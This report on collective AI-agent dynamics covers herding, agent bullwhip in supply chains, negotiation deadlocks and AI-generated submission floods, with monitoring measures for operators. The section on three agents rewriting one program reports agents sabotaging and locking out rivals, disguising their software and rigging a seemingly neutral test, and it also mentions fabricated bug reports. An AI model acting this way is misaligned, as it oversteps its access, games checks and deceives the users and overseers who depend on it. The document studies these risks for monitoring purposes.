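### Alike without contact

In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". They had little opportunity to copy one another. Anthropic also let agents write short fiction on any subject, and several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". This is even clearer evidence of correlated behaviour, because agents in separate runs could not have seen one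 another's titles.

Influence is harder to rule out in Anthropic's other examples, because the agents could communicate. When Anthropic told a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer, which computes realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own code. They also ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect, the agents settled on the same strategy and defected together. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and run on different models.

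Different models can still favour the same answer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by three companies, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Shopping agents agreed less in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. But choices shifted substantially between products when the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version. A seller whose product gained from that shift would have seen a sudden rush of customers, although no agent knew what any other had bought.

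Correlated forecasting errors can overstate how alike models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Every model's error includes the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened, the errors of two forecasters who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of 0.75.

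Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models on multiple-choice tests disappeared once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. It also disappeared when they compared OpenAI's models only with one another, because their method then treated any question those models all got wrong as hard. An operator therefore needs to compare its agents with other models or with people to detect correlated behaviour. Detecting herding requires a comparison with agents on the same model that cannot see what the others choose.

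### The song experiment

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues made this second comparison in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They adapted Music Lab, an online experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, in which people could download songs by unknown bands. The new version used 48 newly generated songs, with titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

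The experiment had 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 models. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far in their own world. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and eight listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence). There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all, and they exchanged no messages.

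An example with three songs and two influence worlds makes the two main measures easier to follow. Each percentage is one song's share of all recommendations in one world.

| | Independent world | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Song B | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Song C | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the independent world | 0 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the shares of recommendations in an influence world differ from those in the independent world. It is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a song's share in the influence world and *q* is its share in the independent world. For World 1 this gives 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.34. A song that nobody recommended in the independent world would make the result infinite, so Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song before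 calculating the shares.

Unpredictability measures how much the influence worlds differ from one another. Between World 1 and World 2, the shares of songs A and B each differ by 0.6 and that of song C by 0, so the average difference is 0.4. With eight worlds, unpredictability is the average over all 28 pairs. If both worlds had ended up like World 1, the divergence would still be 0.34, but unpredictability would be zero. The counts would then be pushing agents in the same direction in both worlds instead of magnifying chance differences in the early choices.

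In the experiment, both measures rose with influence in all 13 models. The raw unpredictability figures are small because they are averages over 48 songs, but one can convert them into the share of recommendations that would have to go to different songs for two worlds to match. For the eight models that do not reason in writing before they answer, two random halves of their independent worlds differed by about 7% of recommendations on average, and two strong-influence worlds by about 70%. Testing these agents only in isolation would have made their collective choices look highly predictable.

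Average divergence was about nine times that in the original human data under weak influence and four times under strong influence. It varied widely between models. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as large.

People were also better at correcting a bad start. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's sequence of choices in half and checked how closely the popularity ranking in each half matched the independent ranking. The match improved in 15 of 16 human worlds, and under weak influence the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Some of the models' worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Correction might still have appeared in longer runs.

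More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general index of capability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Because capability is associated with size, training and reasoning, these correlations don't show which of them reduces herding. The less susceptible models also did not reliably correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on tasks as simple as this one, but think susceptibility could rise again when tasks are harder and agents can talk to one another or gain by conforming.

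The comparison with people is rough because the human participants heard the songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded them instead of recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human data a qualitative benchmark. The comparison between influence and independence within each model is much more reliable, since the songs, personas and instructions were otherwise the same. The difference also remained when agents could read 12 songs instead of four, although average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. But every population ran on a single model, and a mixed population might behave differently.

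### Why testing one agent can mislead

Baumann and Starnini (2026) found in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that testing how a single agent reacts to the choices of others can replace such large experiments only if the test reproduces the agent's position in the network. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent saw a political post and the number of its contacts that had shared it, then decided whether to share it.

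They measured the probability of sharing, *f*(*m*, *k*), when *m* of an agent's *k* contacts had shared the post, using 200 queries for each combination. The fraction of contacts who had shared a post was a poor predictor of whether the agent would share it. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The wording mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, the probability was 82% for a post in favour of gun ownership and at most 23% for each of the other three posts.

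An agent that declines gets another chance whenever a further contact shares the post. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is therefore

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

For example, if the agent's chances of sharing at its first three exposures are 10%, 20% and 40%, the probability that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 57%.

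A mathematical model that used these probabilities closely reproduced the cascades in the full simulations. It also predicted how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. The prediction failed when Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts. In networks where a few agents have very many contacts, the averaged response predicted a large cascade from almost any number of initial sharers, whereas in the full simulations a large cascade required between 6% and 15% of agents to share at the start, depending on the post. A response measured in one large group was no more accurate overall.

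Thresholds like these also make a low branching ratio less reassuring. When few agents have shared a post, each new share prompts hardly any others, so an operator would measure a ratio well below 1. The post can still set off a cascade if more agents share it at the start, because each new share then reaches agents that have already seen several.

Measuring the response of agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. The results come from one model, one prompt and four posts, and the agents had no memory. An agent with a long history would need a more detailed test, and presumably a new one after every model update.

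### Concentration, distance and early movers

The simplest indicator of lost variety is **concentration**, which anyone who can see the agents' choices can calculate. One measure is the effective number of choices, which is *e* raised to the power −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each option's share. It equals 48 if 48 songs are equally popular and 1 if a single song gets every recommendation. In the three-song example, it is 2.8 in the independent world, 2.2 in World 1 and 1.9 in World 2.

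Concentration can be high without herding. Hashemi and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when every choice goes to one song. The average was 0.45 in the models' independent worlds, compared with 0.19 for people. Measuring concentration can also fail to detect herding. Under weak influence, GPT-5 nano's recommendations moved away from its independent choices without becoming more concentrated.

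The result also depends on what counts as a choice. Some models gave Schaeffer and colleagues a list of several metaphors instead of choosing one. Counting every metaphor gives an effective number of 6.2, while leaving out the lists gives 1.9. Scoring free text by similarity of meaning can also overstate convergence. Earlier research had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas exceeded this threshold simply because they answered the same prompt.

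**Distance from an independent control group** better distinguishes herding from similarity between agents. The control agents cannot see others' choices. If they crowd onto the same supplier as the agents that see the order counts, the agents are simply alike, but if only the agents that see the counts crowd together, they are herding. KL divergence measures how much the two groups' choices differ.

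The **influence of the first movers** shows whether early accidents decided the outcome. Hashemi and colleagues correlated the songs' shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among all later agents. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, this correlation was 0.998, while the correlation between shares in the independent world and the influence worlds was only 0.12. For people under weak influence, the correlation between the first 30 participants and later ones was 0.32, lower than the 0.74 correlation with the independent world.

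A high correlation between early and later choices is weak evidence of copying on its own, because similar agents choose similarly whether they come early or late. It needs to be compared with how well the choices of independent agents predict the later ones. If no agent influenced another, 1,440 independent agents should predict later choices better than the first 30 agents do, because they are a larger sample. In the experiment, the first 30 predicted better in 12 of 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence.

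### What a control group costs

Using existing logs would take less work. *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers* (2018) describes a shuffle test, which calculates the ratio of individuals that acted after one of their contacts to those that acted before any of their contacts. It then shuffles the order of events many times to estimate the ratio expected without influence. But Shalizi and Thomas proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) that records alone generally cannot separate influence from similarity when similar individuals tend to be connected and nobody has recorded what makes them similar. An operator can remove much of this problem by recording the model and instructions of its own agents, but a platform that hosts other people's agents often can't record these.

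A control group avoids the problem by hiding the order counts from a random selection of agents. Those agents lose useful information, since a supplier may be popular because earlier buyers found it reliable. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies the same trade-off in medicine. Doctors who use a risk score treat high-risk patients early, which prevents some of the illness that the score predicted, so data from these patients would make an updated score too optimistic. Treating some patients without the score avoids this bias. A larger group of such patients improves the updated score for everyone else but leaves more people without its benefit. Under the paper's assumptions, the total loss need only grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients means only four times the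 loss. If monitoring agents follows a similar rule, a control group would cause less loss per agent on a large platform than on a small one.

The control group has to be large enough for a clear result. If independent agents choose a supplier 10% of the time, an estimate of that share from 100 choices has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and an estimate from 1,000 choices has a standard error of just under 1 point. A platform with 10,000 orders a day that hides the counts from 1% of its agents would need ten days to collect 1,000 choices, and by then herding may have used up the supplier's stock. A small control group also inflates KL divergence. With 48 options and 500 control choices, chance alone produces a value of about 0.05.

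Hiding the counts may not be enough to keep the control group independent. If its agents can see that a product has sold out or gone up in price, they still react to the others' choices, and the measured distance will be too small. They must also receive every model update at the same time as the other agents, or a change like the one in Gemini 2.5 Flash will look like herding.

A platform that wants to keep showing counts can divide its agents into two or more groups and show each group only its own counts, like the parallel worlds in the song experiment. Agents still learn what is popular, though from fewer choices, and a growing difference between the groups shows that early accidents are being magnified. Separating the groups also keeps an unlucky start in one from spreading to the others.

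## Escalation in negotiation and procurement

Buying agents can also mislead their suppliers through the size of their orders. A supplier usually sees what a shop orders but not what it sells. If the shop's agent orders a little extra whenever sales rise, and the supplier's agent does the same with its own orders, a small change in sales can become a large change in orders a few companies up the supply chain. Negotiations can be hard to monitor for a similar reason, because agents may exchange the same number of messages whether they are approaching agreement or moving away from it. To detect either problem, an operator has to track how each agent's orders or offers change in response to those of the others.

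### Why orders vary more than sales

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that customers bought its Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied a good deal, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. The usual measure is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of final customers' demand, so a ratio above 1 means orders vary more than demand.

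Forecasting alone can push the ratio above 1. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 items a day and a delivery takes two days. Every evening its agent orders enough to replace the day's sales and keep two days' expected sales in stock or on the way. It forecasts daily sales as the average of the last five days. One day the shop sells 110. The average rises by 2 and the stock target by 4, so the agent orders 114. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, and the agent orders only 96.

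With a delivery time of *L* days and an average over *p* days, the agent orders (1 + *L*/*p*) times today's sales minus *L*/*p* times the sales of *p* days ago. If each day's sales are independent of the others, the ratio is therefore (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)², or

1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) showed that this is a lower bound, because orders vary even more if the shop also adjusts a safety stock to its recent forecasting errors. For *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the bound is 2.12. If two more companies up the chain forecast in the same way from the orders they receive, the bounds multiply, and the third company's orders vary at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times as much as customers' demand.

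*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, shows that sharing the shop's sales figures with every company reduces the effect but does not remove it. In the example, the ratio at the third company would be 6.3.

So far, each fluctuation grows as it travels up the chain and then ends, so there is no loop. A loop can form when a supplier runs short. Buyers who expect it to ration goods in proportion to orders will order more than they need, which makes the shortage look worse and gives them a reason to inflate their next orders too.

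### Agents playing the Beer Game

The Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, reproduces such a chain. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide weekly how much to order or produce. Only the retailer sees customers' demand, and shipments typically take two weeks. The players pay for holding stock and for filling orders late.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents that could not communicate. They ran each 25-week game 30 times with the same instructions and demand, which was 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 after that. The last row of the table shows the small model Qwen-3 4B after additional training on simulated supply chains.

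| Model | Average total cost | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 |

Even before the training, average costs with Qwen-3 4B were 77% below those of student teams playing the same game. But the model's orders differed widely from run to run, which someone who checked only the average would have missed. The differences were small at the retailer, larger further up the chain, and tended to grow over the weeks. They remained when Long and colleagues kept demand at 4 throughout, so the agents' own decisions must have caused them. Having the model decide each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a sound ordering policy, and the improvement after training supports this conclusion.

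They call this growing disagreement between identical runs "agent bullwhip". They measure it by taking the variance of one company's order in a given week across all the runs, and dividing it by the variance of its customer's order. An operator can calculate this in a simulation before deploying agents. In a live supply chain each week happens only once, so the operator has to compare how much orders and demand vary over time instead. This comparison is unreliable when demand is nearly constant, because the ratio's denominator is then close to zero and even harmless variation in orders looks enormous.

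*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also reports a bullwhip effect among language-model agents in the Beer Game, though their decisions were more stable than people's. The agents combined language models with fixed rules, which may have steadied them. Self-interested agents made the whole supply chain perform worse, and sharing information improved coordination.

Which information to share is less obvious. When Long and colleagues showed every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by about 18% with GPT-5 mini and 25% with Llama 4 Maverick. Telling agents about inventories helped little and often made the swings larger, but in Croson and Donohue's experiment with people, sharing inventory data dampened the swings. (*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) adapts that experiment for language models, with 11 simulated groups playing for 48 weeks under each condition.)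 A remedy that works for human buyers therefore needs to be tested again with agents.

Capping orders at a fixed budget reduced costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick, because it stopped agents from ordering huge amounts after running out of stock. As with a retry budget, the operator should also record the orders that the cap blocked.

### When customers really want more

A real and lasting rise in demand also makes orders overshoot. Suppose the shop's sales double from 100 to 200 a day and stay there, and that the wholesaler and distributor follow the same rule as the shop. The table shows what each company orders per day.

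| | Before | Days 1–5 | Days 6–10 | Days 11–15 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Shop | 100 | 240 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wholesaler | 100 | 296 | 184 | 200 | 200 |
| Distributor | 100 | 374 | 139 | 206 | 200 |

Orders to the factory that supplies the distributor nearly quadruple and then fall by almost two thirds, although customers changed their behaviour only once. An alarm based only on the variance of orders would go off at every company, so the ratio of that variance to the variance of demand works better. Over the ten days before the rise and the ten days after it, the variance of the shop's orders is 3,800 and the variance of its sales is 2,500, a ratio of 1.5. This is below the shop's usual 2.1 because a single lasting change grows less on its way up the chain than daily ups and downs do.

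The operator can also add up how far orders exceed sales. The shop needs 200 extra items once, to cover two days at the higher rate, so its excess stops growing at 200. The distributor's excess should settle at 600, since the goods pass through three such delays. It reaches 872 after five days, then falls back to about 600. If buyers are inflating their orders because they fear a shortage, the excess keeps growing well beyond what the delivery times account for.

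A tough negotiation can raise the ratio without any panic. If a buyer places no orders for ten days while its agent bargains, and then orders 1,000 items at once, its daily orders vary widely even though sales are steady. Comparing monthly totals removes most of this false signal, but an operator that waits for a month's figures may notice a real escalation too late.

### Three agents with one program to rewrite

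Agents can also escalate without ordering anything, as Anthropic showed by giving three agents incompatible instructions. They had to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. All three ran on the same Claude model, and none knew about the others at first. Episodes lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model it tested.

Every model quickly treated the others' interference as deliberate. The agents stopped one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own software, and their countermeasures grew more aggressive with each response. The conflicting instructions that triggered the escalation remained in place throughout.

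Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, with one agent locking the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up, or in a truce that all three accepted. Some were still unsettled when time ran out. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force or remained unsettled.

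The agents that made peace recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked a person to step in. Ability alone did not produce these truces. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

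A truce doesn't necessarily give the users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to keep whichever version of the program performed best. In one, the agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour its own version. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

### Actions that undo another agent's work

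One sign of such a conflict is that one agent undoes another's change and the other agent then restores it. If the program on the shared computer changes from Rust to TypeScript and back to Rust, the monitor counts one such exchange.

Wikipedia provides years of evidence on this measure because its bots, scripts that make routine edits, often undo one another's changes. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) used these reversals to measure disagreement between bots in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010, and found conflict even among bots designed to help. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2018) re-examined such reversals and judged the overwhelming majority to be routine or even collaborative. They estimated that genuine conflict made up at most 4% of bot-to-bot reversals in articles, and probably about 0.5%. At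 0.5%, an alarm on every reversal would give 199 false alarms for each real conflict.

Counting a reversal only if the first agent then restores its change should remove many of these. If one bot marks a page as under construction and another removes the mark when the work is finished, nobody puts it back. The monitor also needs to keep records for a long time. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2024) reports that bots reverse one another much more slowly than people do, but that some pairs continued for years without anyone noticing. A count of reversals per hour would have missed them, but a count for each page over its whole history could have caught them.

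In a tough but healthy negotiation, agents often withdraw their own offers or reopen a clause they had provisionally accepted. The monitor can ignore these changes because neither agent is undoing the other's action. But when demand rises, a supplier that has run out of stock may cancel an order, and the buyer's agent may enter it again the next morning. This looks just like a conflict, so the monitor should also record the reason for each cancellation.

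Reversals stop once one agent has locked the others out, so a low count of reversals can then be mistaken for a sign that all is well. An operator therefore needs a separate alarm for when any agent removes another's access. The operator also needs a log of each agent's actions that the agents cannot alter, because some of Anthropic's agents planned to make their software look like a rival's.

### Offers that move without getting closer

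One obvious indicator in a negotiation is the number of rounds in which neither side concedes. The table shows two invented negotiations over the price of a machine part, in dollars.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy: seller asks | 440 | 440 | 440 | 425 | 425 | 410 |
| Healthy: buyer offers | 380 | 380 | 380 | 395 | 395 | 410 |
| Deadlocked: seller asks | 440 | 430 | 440 | 430 | 440 | 430 |
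| Deadlocked: buyer offers | 380 | 370 | 380 | 370 | 380 | 370 |

An alarm triggered by missing concessions would flag the healthy negotiation and miss the deadlocked one. The healthy negotiation has two consecutive rounds without a concession, perhaps because the agents are discussing the delivery date. In the deadlocked one, an agent concedes in every round after the first, but the other agent retreats by the same amount, so the gap stays at $60.

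*Sharing the Road* (2026) reports a deadlock of this kind between language-model agents representing a human-driven and an automated vehicle. The agents adjusted their bids, but their claims still added up to 1.15 in all five rounds, too much for both to be met. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) describes what appears to be the same exchange and adds that both agents had an aggressive role.

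The operator can instead count the turns without progress, and reset the count only when the gap reaches a new low. In the table, this count never exceeds 2 in the healthy negotiation but reaches 5 in the deadlocked one. If the agents are also bargaining over delivery or a warranty, each newly agreed clause should reset the count too.

The size of a concession is harder to judge. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, divides each move by the gap between the agent's previous offer and the worst price it would accept. If the seller's minimum is $405, its first concession in the healthy negotiation is 15/35, or 43%, of that gap. The second is also $15, but it is 15/20, or 75%, of the remaining gap. Only the seller's operator can calculate this, because the minimum is secret. The formula also ignores direction, so a monitor that used it unchanged would count the deadlocked seller's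 return from $430 to $440 as a concession.

People normally hold firm for long periods when they negotiate. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models bargaining over a house that was worth $235,000 to the buyer and at least $225,000 to the seller. The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers and calculated what share of the negotiation fell outside its period of rapid concessions. For people, this share was 64% for buyers and 72% for sellers, and they typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Buyers running on GPT-4.1 mini conceded steadily, scoring below 1%, and typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum. Individual scores are imprecise because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the negotiations lasted only about six turns. Still, an alarm for rigidity would have gone off more often for the people,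 even though they reached balanced deals.

When demand rises, sellers have good reason to hold firm or raise their prices, and the gap between offers may stop shrinking in many negotiations at once. The operator can compare each negotiation with others over the same product. If only one pair is stuck, its agents are probably the problem. If all of them are stuck, the cause could be scarcity or a model update that made every seller's agent concede less.

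### Time to settlement

How long agents take to settle is a poor guide to whether the outcome is good. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu had agents bargain over the quantity and price of a supply contract for up to ten rounds. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of cases and took 2.98 rounds on average, while a theoretical model of rational bargaining predicts 1.25. The most capable models took longer than the least capable ones (3.25 rounds against 2.75) but achieved more of the possible joint profit (98.9% against 91.0%), so an alarm set at three rounds would have interrupted many of the best negotiations. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, which the most capable never did.

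A much later alarm can still be useful if it is based on the right cases. An average over settled disputes leaves out those that never end. In Anthropic's experiment, most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were over within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still open after four. The operator should track the share of disputes still open after, say, two hours, counting only those that began at least two hours ago. Otherwise a rise in demand that starts many new negotiations would make the share look too small. Negotiations are better measured in rounds than in hours, because busy suppliers may take longer to reply.

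A short time to settlement can also reflect a bad outcome, such as one agent locking out its rivals within ten minutes. In some Mythos episodes, the conflict seemed to end with a lockout, but the winner later undid it and the agents agreed on a truce.

The record should therefore show how each case ended. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over cars, electronics and houses for up to 30 rounds. They gave some buyers less money than the seller had paid for the goods, so in those cases the right outcome was no deal. They also warn that agents can get stuck in long negotiations without agreeing, but they recorded any negotiation that reached round 30 as a rejection. A count of rejections would mix sensible refusals with deadlocks.

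## Floods of AI-generated submissions and human review queues

People have to check much of what AI systems produce. Magazine editors, journal referees and free software maintainers can each handle only so many items a day, and language models have made it much easier to send them more. These reviewers can be overloaded like a server, but there are no error messages to count when it happens.

### A queue that looks fine until it is nearly full

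Suppose a team can review 100 items a day. In the simplest queue model, items arrive independently at random times, some take longer to review than others, and the team handles them in order. If *a* items arrive each day, the average time from arrival to the end of review is 1/(100 − *a*) days.

| Arrivals per day | Average number in the system | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.05 days |
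| 95 | 19 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 99 | 1 day |
| 120 | grows by 20 a day | keeps growing |

For a team that can review 100 items a day, an increase from 80 to 95 arrivals a day adds less than four hours to the average wait, but an increase from 95 to 99 adds another 19 hours. After a month at 120 arrivals a day, 600 items are waiting and a new one takes six days to reach a reviewer. If arrivals then return to 80 a day, the team needs another month to catch up.

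Steady growth can therefore cause a sudden failure. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, rose by 14.3% from 2024 to 2025. At that growth rate, the team's arrivals would take about 15 months to rise from 80 to 95 a day, and the average time by then would still be only five hours. Arrivals would reach 100 a day less than five months later.

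The backlog also varies a lot by chance. At 95 arrivals a day, the team would have 40 or more items on hand about 13% of the time, so a backlog of 40 does not show that arrivals exceed capacity. Spare capacity gives an earlier warning because it has fallen from 20 reviews a day to 5 by the time arrivals reach 95.

But human capacity is hard to measure. Achim cites data from a large journal submission system, where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over that period, so reviewers agreed to at least as many reviews as before, even though the acceptance rate alone would suggest that capacity had halved. Reviewers can also hide an overload by hurrying, which keeps waiting times short but makes the reviews worse.

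### Clarkesworld, arXiv and curl

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions on 20 February 2023. It had received 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, its editor Neil Clarke says in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023). The magazine typically received about 1,100 stories a month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*, so genuine stories were arriving at close to the normal rate and the machine-written ones were additional. Clarkesworld reopened the following month, but the problem continued elsewhere. Locus' *2023 Magazine Summary* (2024) reports that AI had written at least 294 of the 1,149 stories that Asimov's Science Fiction received in December 2023. Tools that Clarke had developed helped Asimov's editor weed them out.

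arXiv has tightened its rules three times since October 2025. It first required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere, after receiving hundreds of review articles. 404 Media notes that arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, Jones (2026) reports. In May, arXiv clarified that anyone who submits unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, risks a one-year suspension.

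According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's rejection rate had risen by July, and the number of papers held for closer checks had risen even faster, putting a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. Someone watching only total submissions would have missed this. Submissions grew from 208,493 in 2023 to 248,823 in 2024 and 284,486 in 2025, so growth slowed from 19% to 14%.

Smaller archives and journals report similar trouble. engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) says the engineering archive declined roughly half of its submissions after AI-generated spam surged around the middle of the year. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* reports that the journal rejected 9% of submissions because of invented references. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) names the surge in submissions as the main cause of worse reviews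 at machine-learning conferences.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes accounts of the security reports it receives. In *The pressure*, he puts the number of installations at about thirty billion, so a serious flaw could affect almost everyone who uses a computer. From 2019, curl paid bounties for reports of real vulnerabilities. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports, about six a month, and the project confirmed 73 of them, about 15%. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that language models had made up. curl stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026.

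At first this seemed to work. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that reports had become less frequent but warned that it was too early to be sure. curl had switched reporting platforms at the same time, so it is unclear which change made the difference. The project returned to its previous platform on 1 March. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, estimated that reports were arriving at slightly more than double the 2025 rate, and by the time of *The pressure* there was more than one a day.

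These reports were much better. By June curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, up from 13 a week earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a single automated email in November that claimed 45 vulnerabilities, all found by Anthropic's scanning service. The maintainers confirmed five, treated 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed the other four. Invented reports had almost disappeared since the spring, but accurate ones had now brought the maintainers close to exhaustion. Other projects had complained of poor AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), but in January curl had not yet seen this problem.

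### Cheap production or a loop?

A flood of submissions is a case of runaway dynamics only if earlier submissions cause later ones. Floods can also happen without that link, because people may send more when each item takes less effort to write.

The flood of submissions to Clarkesworld is consistent with stories taking little effort to produce. Clarke told Fortune (2023) that the senders had no hope of selling him these stories, and he blamed people pursuing a "side hustle". Willison (2023) quotes him as saying that websites promoting ways to earn money by writing sent people to magazines that were always open to submissions. Senders who give so little thought to their chances of acceptance are unlikely to react when an editor becomes slower or less accurate.

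Researchers do care about their chances, and a loop is more plausible among them. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model how authors decide whether to try a prestigious journal. An author who submits gives up *c*, which includes the delay if the journal rejects the paper, and gains *v* if the journal accepts it. An author submits if the chance of acceptance is greater than *c*/*v*. If *v* is five times *c*, the chance must be above 20%.

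If submissions rise, the journal has to ask more of its reviewers or use less suitable ones, so their judgements become less accurate. A mediocre paper's chance of acceptance might rise from 15% to 22%, enough that its author now submits it, which adds to the reviewers' work. Reviewers also reject good papers more often, and the authors then try other journals. If a paper's chance at each journal falls from 50% to 25%, the average number of attempts it needs rises from two to four. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) finds a similar effect in a model of conferences, where the review load closely follows the number of papers just above the acceptance threshold, because these typically go through several rounds.

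If 100 extra submissions made reviews bad enough to attract another 30, the branching ratio would be 0.3 and the total increase would be about 143. Bergstrom and Gross chose their numbers for illustration, so we can't use their model to estimate the real ratio. Each author in the model has exactly one manuscript, so extra manuscripts written with AI would be an outside trigger whose effect the loop would amplify.

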